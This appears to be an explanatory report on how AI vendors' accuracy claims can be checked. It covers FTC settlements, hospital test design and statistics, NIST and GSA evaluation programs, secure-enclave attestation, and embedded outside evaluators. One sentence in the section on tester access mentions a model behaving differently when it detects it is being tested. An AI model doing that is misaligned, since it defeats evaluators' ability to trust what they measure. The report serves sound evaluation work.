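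If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones, because 74.5% is the average of 53.2% and 95.8%. It would then have missed nearly half of the AI-written texts but seldom accused a human writer. The complaint calls the tool barely better than a coin toss for users who wanted to know whether others would detect their AI-written copy, which is fair for those users. But for an editor checking freelancers' articles, a coin toss would be far worse than the tool, because it would accuse half of the honest writers.

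The April announcement also attributed the 53% figure to "independent testing". The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model. The lower scores were in the same place as the score Workado advertised, so the company could have found them.

The commissioners approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order doesn't require it to pay anything. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC also requires it to keep its test data and records of how it kept training data out of the tests. Workado must also record why it thinks the test data suit the expected uses, a requirement that addresses what went wrong in this case.

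These records are for the FTC, and customers have no right to see them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order the FTC later issued contains no such duty, although one clause still refers to a provision on a "public statement". Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools to outside testers. The FTC declined, replying that evidence can include independent testing but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

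### A ranking that anyone could look up

IntelliVision Technologies sold facial recognition software used in products such as home security systems. It told trade customers that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Its website claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company had no tests to support the accuracy and bias claims, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus artificial variants of those images.

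Customers could have checked the accuracy claim for free. NIST tests facial recognition algorithms from many vendors and publishes the results, and IntelliVision had submitted its own in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In December 2023, IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the best 100 by false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which the software fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth.

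Rankings depend on the test, even when the tester is independent. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that an IntelliVision algorithm placed 74th and 95th in another NIST test. Neither rank justifies the phrase "one of the highest", but a vendor able to choose which test to quote would choose this one.

No test could have supported the promise of zero bias. A large enough test can show that the difference in error rates between two groups is smaller than a tenth of a percentage point, for example, but not that it is zero. A vendor that tests carefully will nearly always have a nonzero figure to report.

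The FTC announced its case against IntelliVision in December 2024 and later finalized an order prohibiting the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy.

### Missed knives and false alarms

Evolv Technologies sells AI-based weapons scanners for the entrances of schools and stadiums. It marketed them as more accurate than metal detectors and able to ignore harmless objects such as laptops and water bottles. The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that these claims were misleading, and settled the case at the same time.

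In October 2022, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used in a stabbing. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went up to 50%. Hardly anyone who enters a school carries a weapon, so the scanner presumably stopped about half of the people it screened.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a less sensitive one, even though no customer could get both at once. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* cites a 2021 test at a football stadium in Ohio, in which Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time.

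Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It stressed that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology and that the settlement involved no payment. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about accuracy, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence.

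The order also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more, or had deployed extra ones after more than 45 days of use, probably on the reasoning that these schools knew how well the scanners worked. A school can count false alarms every morning, but a month's trial would show little about missed weapons unless staff carried test weapons through the scanners, because a weapon that nobody notices leaves no record.

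Evolv's evidence included a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS⁴) at the University of Southern Mississippi. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, from the security industry publication IPVM, reports that Evolv paid for the test, that neither party disclosed the payment, and that the center let Evolv set the evaluation criteria and heavily edit the final report. IPVM bases this on more than 1,000 pages of documents. If its account is right, a school that insisted on third-party evidence would have received a university report that the vendor had helped write.

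### What the FTC has pursued since

The US government has since changed its policy on AI enforcement. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the Trump administration, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. That order was based on what users might do with the tool, not on a false claim about its performance.

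The orders on accuracy claims seem to remain in effect. DiResta, a lawyer writing in August 2026, uses Workado as an example of the FTC's current approach. In May 2026, the FTC still listed Evolv and IntelliVision among its AI cases, with no note that it had set either order aside.

None of the FTC's 2026 cases that DiResta and other lawyers discuss depends on a measured accuracy rate. The closest is Growth Cave, which claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to customers by hand (DLA Piper, 2026). Air AI agreed to a settlement with an $18 million judgment, mainly over promises about earnings and refunds, although the FTC had also accused it of misrepresenting its products' performance. A group of advertising companies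 claimed to target ads using conversations captured by people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists.

In cases like these, the investigator only has to show that the product doesn't do what the seller promised. Proving that a summarizer is 91% accurate, not 98% as advertised, takes a test set, expert readers and an agreed definition of an error. An agency with limited staff has good reason to prefer the simpler cases, even if inflated scores affect more buyers.

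The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 does cover the second kind. As DiResta summarizes it, an AI system's wrong answers don't necessarily make its vendor's conduct deceptive, but misrepresenting how likely they are can. Advertising a low hallucination rate without a sound test to support it would fit that description. Under the statement, a company also can't correct a misleading impression with a disclosure buried in its terms of service. The statement describes how the FTC would apply existing law and sets no standard for a sound test.

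### How much the cases prove

Enforcers choose which cases to pursue, so the four companies with disputed figures can't show how common inflated claims are. Agencies are also more likely to act when a product causes visible harm or someone has already published contrary evidence, so the known cases are probably more extreme than the typical one.

Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv and Pieces all settled without admitting wrongdoing. A company may settle because the allegations are true or because a settlement without a fine costs less than a trial. No court heard expert testimony on any of these accuracy figures, so the complaints are one side's account. The FTC's complaints are specific enough, though, for readers to check some of the numbers against public sources.

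Unlike the enforcement cases, the Ontario audit shows how common errors were across a whole group of vendors. It covers all 20 approved AI scribe vendors, which took the same test, so the errors can't be the result of an investigator picking out the worst companies. If anything, the selection favored better vendors, because the audit's counts leave out those that failed to qualify. But the Auditor General did not publish the recordings, the notes or each vendor's score, so a doctor with one of the 20 scribes can't tell from the audit whether it was one of the 12 that recorded the wrong drug.

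When the public can check a vendor's claim against a measurement, someone other than the enforcer had usually made that measurement before the case. Students in Norway had tested Workado's model, NIST had tested IntelliVision's, and a school had found the limits of Evolv's scanner while using it at its entrance. No comparable outside figure became public in the Pieces case, and two years after the settlement the public still doesn't know how often the company's summaries contained a severe hallucination.

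## What an independent test would have to do

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, the letter that tells the family doctor what happened in the hospital. The vendor advertises a serious error rate "below 1%". The hospital can check that figure on its own patients without an attorney general's powers, provided that the people who choose the records and judge the summaries don't depend on the vendor.

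Two sets of guidance from 2026 cover much of the work. AI 800-2 is a NIST draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside testers written by public institutes from nine countries and the EU. The network completed it in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither deals with hospital records, so the hospital would have to work out the medical details itself.

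### Turning "below 1%" into a testable claim

The vendor's figure doesn't specify which summaries it covers or what makes an error serious. A testable version might read: "When version 4.2 drafts discharge summaries for adults leaving this hospital's medical wards, fewer than 1% contain a serious error before a doctor edits them." Counting errors after editing would partly measure the doctors' work. This claim doesn't cover children or surgical patients, so the test can't show how well the tool works for them.

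The network recommends defining what a test measures before running it, and listing what it leaves out. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports similar advice in AI 800-2, which also recommends documenting whether a benchmark measures the quality of interest or only a proxy for it. For this hospital, a leaderboard rate on news articles is a proxy.

The next step is to write rules for grading errors. The examples below are only illustrations, and the hospital's clinicians would have to agree on their own:

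| Grade | Something added or changed | Something left out |
|---|---|---|
| Serious (could harm the patient) | A drug dose ten times too high | A penicillin allergy |
| Moderate (could delay care or waste time) | The wrong week for a follow-up visit | A blood test that the family doctor should repeat |
| Minor | The wrong ward | The name of a consulted specialist |

Omissions are easy to overlook in a well-written summary. To catch them, a clinician should read the record and list what the summary must contain before seeing the tool's version. Two clinicians can then grade each summary separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The specialists who labeled FaithBench often disagreed at first, so the hospital should try out its grading rules on a few dozen practice summaries and revise them before the real test.

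In their comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University argue that averages hide the difference between harmless and disastrous failures. They want testers to report how severe the failures were, including the worst cases. A tool with minor errors in 5% of its summaries may be a better purchase than one with serious errors in 2%, even though the second would score better on a simple error count.

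### Choosing the records

The fairest source is a complete list of recent discharges, from which a computer picks at random. If staff choose the records, they may avoid the ones with 300 pages of scanned letters. But a random sample contains few patients of any unusual kind. If 2% of patients stay longer than a month, a sample of 630 would include about 13 of them. The hospital could test 150 such patients separately and still count them as 2% in the overall rate. With a serious error rate of 4% for long stays and 0.5% for everyone else, the overall rate would be:

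(0.02 × 4%) + (0.98 × 0.5%) = 0.57%

After a patient has gone home, the record usually contains the discharge letter that a doctor wrote, and a tool being tested on that record can copy it. The tester has to restore each record to its state just before the doctor wrote the letter. The sepsis studies had a similar problem when they counted predictions that the model made after treatment began.

The vendor must not see the test records in advance, so if it needs some of the hospital's records to set up the tool, the hospital should give it different ones. The network suggests three separate sets as a starting point: two to five items for exploring, about 70% to 80% of the rest for adjusting prompts and settings, and the other 20% to 30% for the final result. It calls reporting results on items already used for tuning "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.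 The hospital should first work out how many records the final test needs, then see how many it can spare for tuning. It should also keep all of a patient's records in the same set, for the same reason as with the melanoma pictures.

NIST follows the same principle in a blind testing program described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A hospital has a harder time keeping its records unseen if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor receives each record when the test begins. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the records or train on them, but drawing new records for the next test is safer.

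### Running the product as sold

Hospital staff should run the tool in their usual record system, with the settings they would use on the wards. They should generate only one summary per record and keep it, whereas Ontario's scribe vendors could have run the recordings several times and kept the best result.

The network advises testers to log all inputs and outputs, along with the model version, settings, prompts and the company that serves the model. Two companies can serve the same model with different results, for instance because one uses a compressed copy or accepts less text at a time. In a hospital, a limit on text length could keep the tool from processing the end of a long record.

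The guide also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large discrepancy may indicate a faulty setup. This is sensible, but a tester who looks for faults only when the results are worse than the developer's will tend to end up near the developer's figure, so surprisingly good results need the same scrutiny.

### Measuring the judge's mistakes

Having two clinicians read every summary is expensive, so the hospital may want a judge model to do the first pass. The network recommends checking such a judge against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can push testers toward qualities that a machine can score easily. Here, testers would probably miss omissions, which judges like Vectara's don't measure.

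Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries and the judge flags 60, of which clinicians confirm that 15 contain serious errors. Counting only those 15 would give a rate of 1.5%. Clinicians also read a random sample of 200 of the 940 summaries that the judge passed, and find serious errors in two. That suggests about nine of the 940 contain serious errors, which raises the estimated rate to 2.4%. Because the sample contained only two, the real number among the 940 could be anywhere from two to about 30, and the only way to narrow that range is to read more of them.

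The correction of Vectara's rates had to take the judge's sensitivity and specificity from another dataset, which this approach avoids. The clinicians shouldn't know which summaries the judge flagged, or they may read the others less carefully.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organizations also signed, reports that people who checked the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. A faulty template is a flaw in the test rather than the product, so missing it can be unfair to the vendor.

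Clinicians make mistakes too, so the vendor should be able to challenge their verdicts. But it will only challenge the errors counted against it. To keep the process fair, somebody should also recheck a random sample of the summaries the clinicians passed.

### How many summaries are enough

If a tool's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent summaries contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. After an error-free test, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

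(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The approximation is slightly too high for small tests, so the first figure below comes from the exact formula.)

| Independent outputs with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 214 | about 1.4% |
| 300 | about 1% |
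| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The last row shows how much evidence Pieces would have needed to support its advertised rate. The second row shows the size of the first face-matching test in Ontario. Even if the software had made no mistakes, that test could not have supported a failure rate below 1.4%.

A test needs a separate sample for each patient group whose results it reports. NFHA wants tests in areas such as health care and housing to report performance by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. If a hospital's sample includes 20 patients who needed an interpreter and the tool makes no errors on them, its error rate for such patients could still be 14%. Supporting the 1% claim for this group would take about 300 patients with no errors. A hospital that can't find that many could test 100, which with no errors would support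 a bound of 3%, and report that bound instead.

The tester should also choose the patient groups beforehand. If a tester compares 20 groups and the tool works equally well for all of them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. An alarming result for one group is therefore a reason to test more patients from that group before drawing a conclusion.

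### Fixing the pass mark in advance

A rule that allows no errors is simple but harsh on good products. Imagine a tool with a true serious error rate of 0.2%, five times better than the vendor's claim. It has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 summaries without an error. The hospital can allow a few errors if it tests more summaries:

| Serious errors allowed | Summaries needed to support "below 1%" | Chance that a tool with a 0.2% rate passes |
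|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |
| 3 | 775 | 93% |

Under each of these rules, a tool with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. Testing 630 summaries and allowing two errors seems a reasonable compromise, since the good tool then usually passes and the clinicians still have a manageable workload.

The 5% figure holds only if the hospital chooses the rule before it sees any results. A bad product gets extra chances if the tester keeps adding summaries until it passes, or if the vendor demands another test after every failure. With five attempts, the tool with a 1% rate has about a 23% chance of passing at least once.

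Researchers guard against this by preregistering a study, which means recording the plan before collecting data. The network considers this best practice and extends it to drafting the report before the tester sets up the model. The plan should also specify what happens if the tool fails. NFHA asked NIST to recommend actions for that case, and a hospital can write consequences into its contract, such as a right to cancel.

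As with the melanoma detector, the pass mark depends on the use. The Princeton University researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an AI agent that assists a person but not for one that works alone. If doctors do read every draft, the hospital can tolerate more errors than it could in letters sent automatically.

### Ten summaries of one patient

The rule of three assumes that the summaries are independent. Suppose the hospital gets its 300 summaries by taking ten from each of 30 patients. The tool may misread a confusing medication list all ten times and read a clear one correctly all ten times, in which case the last nine summaries from each patient add little information.

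Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if summaries of the same patient are no more alike than summaries of different patients, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m summaries per patient, the sample is worth roughly:

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the 300 summaries are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound after an error-free test rises from 1% to between 5% and 6%. At ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 30, one for each patient. The simplest solution is to use one summary per patient.

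Repeated runs, like the five per task in Princeton University's tests, can still show whether a tool fails on the same records each time. If the tool always makes errors on handwritten medication lists, the hospital can tell doctors to check those lists, but errors that appear in only some runs are harder to guard against.

### Accuracy on these records or on the next ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular items in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items of that kind the test could have included. The hospital needs to know generalized accuracy because it would use the system on new patients, and those in its sample have already been discharged.

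Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the tester could have drawn different questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes a report on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully call its model significantly better on a benchmark without having shown that it would do better on new questions.

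Keller and colleagues also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logic. When a question was repeated, their answers were more consistent on the table set, but their results varied more between questions. Repeating questions therefore adds little to a test like the table set, so the tester needs more questions.

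Suppose a tester runs 100 questions ten times each and the model gets 83% of the answers right. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points if differences between questions account for about 85% of the variation in results, and 2.0 points if they account for about 20%. Running 1,000 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers but reduce the standard error to 1.2 points in both cases.

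The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. These models usually give a narrower range for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data. They still have to assume that the test items resemble the cases of interest, so a precise estimate for one hospital's medical wards may be wrong for a children's hospital.

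### Retesting after updates

When the vendor replaces version 4.2, the hospital's test result is for a product it no longer uses. A full retest after every minor change would be impractical, so the contract should require notice of updates and distinguish small ones from large ones. Running the old and new versions on the same fresh records saves time because clinicians can concentrate on the summaries that differ. They still have to read some that don't, since both versions may make the same mistake. A quick test of 100 records with no serious errors only rules out rates above 3%, which is enough to catch a disastrous update but not to show that the "below 1%" claim holds for the new version.

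The judge model can change as well. NFHA found that its test depended on a judge model that the supplier could withdraw, and it recommends planning for a replacement. A hospital that switches judges should first have the new one score the old, human-labeled summaries, so that differences between the judges aren't mistaken for a change in the tool.

Between tests, the hospital can count the serious corrections doctors make to the drafts. A sudden increase is a useful warning, but a low count may only mean that doctors have stopped reading carefully.

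### What NIST's drafts settle

NIST released the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. As of early December, NIST's announcements listed no final version. The office that wrote the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Smith, it tells testers to report the uncertainty in a score and not to make claims beyond what they tested. It also treats whether to allow internet access during a test as an important decision, because a model might look up the answers. The Princeton University comment says that the draft encourages testers to consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging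 practice.

The practices in the AI 800-2 draft are voluntary. Smith reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks are most suitable for structured tasks with verifiable answers and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Summarizing a record for a doctor to edit is partly subjective and involves a person. A vendor that followed every practice in the draft would have a better-documented score, but the hospital would still need clinicians to read summaries.

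The network's guide doesn't fill this gap, because it covers running existing tests but not building new ones or interpreting the results, the two hardest parts of the hospital's job. It also repeatedly refers readers to AI 800-2 for details, so a vendor that cites both is relying partly on the same unfinished draft twice.

A third document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the hospital needs. It introduces the draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) As in a decathlon, a system goes through several "events", which produce data on the qualities the organization wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST took comments until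 6 October and invited procurement specialists to send them.

This flexibility makes the framework weak proof of compliance, a point Corporate Compliance Insights' *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* makes in its title. Two vendors could follow the framework and test different things, so a buyer who reads "assessed under NIST AI 200-2" in a brochure would still have to ask which events the vendor chose.

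### How much the tester needs to see

Testers can work with very different amounts of access:

| Access | What a tester can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the vendor's test suits the claim | Whether the reported results are true |
| Use of the product | The error rate on the buyer's own records | Later changes to the product and the causes of errors |
| Logs | Which version wrote each summary, and how often it failed in daily use | Errors that nobody noticed or recorded |
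| Model internals | Signs of contamination, and whether a fixed copy gives the same results | Whether the rest of the product works |

Documents can be enough to reject a product. Ontario's ministry, for example, could have seen from the vendor's own report that the face-matching test was too small. But documents can't confirm a good result, because a fabricated report may look as tidy as an honest one.

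Ordinary use of the product is the most valuable kind of access for a hospital, because it lets the hospital measure the error rate. Magesh and colleagues tested the legal research tools this way. Logs add evidence that the tested version is still the one in use. The Princeton University researchers also found problems in full transcripts that final scores didn't show. In tests of customer service agents, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

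The hospital would learn little more about a model's error rate from access to its internals. That access is more useful to a tester who has to find out why a model fails, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A hospital that has to bargain over a summarizing tool should prioritize logs and notice of updates over model weights.

### Proving which model produced a score

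A vendor can let outsiders verify that its model produced a particular score without handing over the model. One way is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware signs a record of the software it is running, which is called attestation. If that record also includes digital fingerprints of the model, the test items and the scoring code, anyone with the original fingerprints can tell whether any of them was replaced.

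*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on private data, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The Anthropic staff supplied a model and the institute staff supplied test questions, each with a mock version that the other group could inspect. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, and both organizations reviewed and approved it. The real model and questions then went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, which released only the result and then shut down.

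The test used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Approving and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the test and returning the result. Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting two organizations to agree on a computation, since the enclave slows the chips by less than 5%. They also acknowledge that the model's architecture was visible in the pilot, and that larger clusters of chips could leak information through the timing of their communications.

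The pilot used a public model as a stand-in, but OpenMined appears to have gone further since, judging by its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In March 2026, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) described a research agreement with OpenMined on tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential.

Anyone relying on an enclave has to trust the chip's maker and whoever runs the service that verifies its signatures. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves. An alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. It doesn't require trust in a chip, but producing one for a large model takes far more computing power than running the model.

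Neither method can show that the test was any good. An attested score can be genuine even if the questions are too easy or the judge model misses half of the errors. A vendor could also have trained the model on the questions, or attested 50 runs and published the best. The record does not show that the hospital will receive the same model unless the vendor also attests the one that serves its customers. Attestation mainly supports the first of the six inferences behind a vendor's score, that the vendor obtained the score honestly, and it can help with the fifth, that the tested version is the one on sale.

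### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Clinicians' time is likely to be the largest expense. If two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on each of 630 summaries, the test takes 315 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $31,500. A large hospital might reasonably pay that before signing a contract worth millions, but a small clinic could not. Using a judge model reduces how much clinicians have to read but adds uncertainty about the errors it misses.

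No single hospital could test a claim of one serious error in 100,000 summaries. One clinician would take about 40 years to read the 300,000 summaries needed, at 15 minutes each. Suppose a judge model catches 80% of serious errors and flags 5% of all summaries. The tester would then need 375,000 summaries to make up for the errors the judge misses, but clinicians would only have to read the 18,750 flagged ones, which would still take about 4,700 hours. Someone would also have to establish the 80% figure, perhaps by planting known errors in correct summaries, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A buyer is better off asking the vendor for a claim that is practical to check.

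Privacy rules may prevent outside testers from reading real records. Removing names and dates helps, but it changes the test. A tool that confuses two patients with the same surname can't make that mistake if the surnames are gone, and carelessly altered dates can make a correct summary look wrong. Artificial records avoid the privacy problem but are usually tidier than real ones. The hospital can use the original records if its own clinicians read them on site and an outside statistician sees only the grades.

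The hospital only has to use the product for this kind of test, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than vendors may suggest. It does need permission to publish the result or share it with other hospitals, and a vendor may resist giving it for reasons other than secrecy.

Sharing would also reduce each clinic's cost. Ten clinics that contributed 63 records each could run the 630-summary test for about $3,150 apiece. The result would be an average across the ten, so it could conceal one clinic whose scanned records the tool reads badly. That clinic's own 63 summaries might not reveal the problem either, because finding no serious errors in them would only rule out a serious-error rate above about 5%.

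## Who tests and audits independently now

A small clinic that can't afford its own test has to rely on somebody else's. Government agencies and nonprofit groups now test some AI systems or inspect the companies that make them. How useful their findings are to the clinic depends on who chose the test, who paid for it, how much the tester saw, who controls publication, and what happens to a product that fails.

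### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs volunteered models on data their developers haven't seen. In its road map for the program, NIST (2026) offers to act as a "neutral 3rd party". Outside organizations contribute private datasets with a task for each, developers contribute models, and NIST does the testing and scoring in a closed environment. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far:

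| Task | Items | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Reviewing variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function puts misses and false alarms on one scale. In its usual form it is:

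cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share without)

Suppose 5% of images show an emergency. System A misses 20% of the emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images, while system B misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 10%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, A has the lower weighted error (0.11 against 0.12). If a miss is 20 times as bad, B has the lower weighted error (0.15 against 0.21). A fire department that weighs the two errors differently from NIST would need to see both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

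In its AITE program, NIST posts the results of every submitted system under the name of the organization that submitted it, whereas vendors on Chatbot Arena could test dozens of variants and publish one. But vendors can choose not to take part in AITE, and buyers can't yet infer anything from a vendor's absence, because the program started with results from a single example model. The only penalty for a poor result is a low published score.

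None of the three tasks involves summarizing documents, although NIST plans to add natural language. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that a result is not an endorsement. A group of hospitals might get more from AITE by contributing data. If NIST accepted a set of their patient records with a summarizing task, the hospitals would get measurements of leading models without running the test themselves. They would still have to test the finished product, since AITE tests models.

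### Unannounced tests for government contractors

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has gone further than the White House memorandum on buying language models. Its contract clause 552.239-7001 gives the government the right to run its own tests. GSA published a revised draft of the clause for comment on 17 June 2026, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

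*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes automated tests that the government could have run at any time, without notice, using its own benchmarks. It would have had to reveal those benchmarks only if it cited the results as grounds for acting against the contractor. A contractor that failed to fix a violation of the "unbiased AI principles", which include truthfulness, could have lost the contract and owed part of the cost of removing the system.

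Under this arrangement, the vendor doesn't choose the test, and it can't train on questions it has never seen or pick the best of ten results. It also can't tell whether the test is any good, which was the main complaint of the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies. A company could honestly try to follow the principles and still lose its contract because an official read them differently. The association expects companies to raise their prices to cover this risk. It wants the government to commit to a general description of its benchmarks when it signs the contract, and to give companies time to correct a failure.

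A chatbot that meets the required standard can also fail a test by chance. Suppose an agency tests a chatbot every month on 200 new questions and requires 95% of the answers to be right. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 96% would fail about 18% of these tests and would have about a 91% chance of failing at least one in a year. A contractor that can't see the method can't tell bad luck from a real fault. The agency could require a second failure on a larger test before it acts, and it could publish that rule without revealing any questions.

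The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to use "widely available evaluation methods" instead of undisclosed ones. Contractors could then check the results, but vendors have had the most opportunity to train on widely available benchmarks.

Other objections concern who should be responsible for a failure. Many contractors build their products on another company's model, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that these contractors can't control how truthful the model is. This lack of control is a reason to adjust the penalties, but the government still needs to know how often the product is wrong. The coalition's stronger objection is that the draft requires a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool without giving objective criteria. Without such criteria, a tester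 can't show that a benchmark measures neutrality, whether or not the benchmark is secret.

The June draft gave the buyer a right to test, but it still let a contractor demonstrate due diligence with a signed attestation from the model's developer. The coalition replied that large developers don't sign such statements for individual customers, and proposed relying on published documents such as security certificates. An agency could learn very little about truthfulness from those documents.

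After the comments, which included objections from Palantir and Nvidia (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), GSA made several concessions. It then issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause has been in force since 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy, and that their liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. The government keeps its right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time. Will's account does not mention whether agencies may still keep their benchmarks secret.

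The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists ways to demonstrate compliance with the final version, including getting attestations from subcontractors, passing the requirements down to them and documenting due diligence. It also notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the terms could change again. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause will work in practice.

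The clause gives agencies the right to test but doesn't require them to. An agency could include it in every contract and never run a benchmark, leaving the contractor's product no better verified than before. For private buyers, the most useful part may be the terms on updates. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. He would use the same structure in private contracts, but warns that other buyers lack GSA's bargaining power.

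### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside testers now work inside the companies they assess. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

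METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it, and it can't order the company to do anything. Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can restrict what the bank does.

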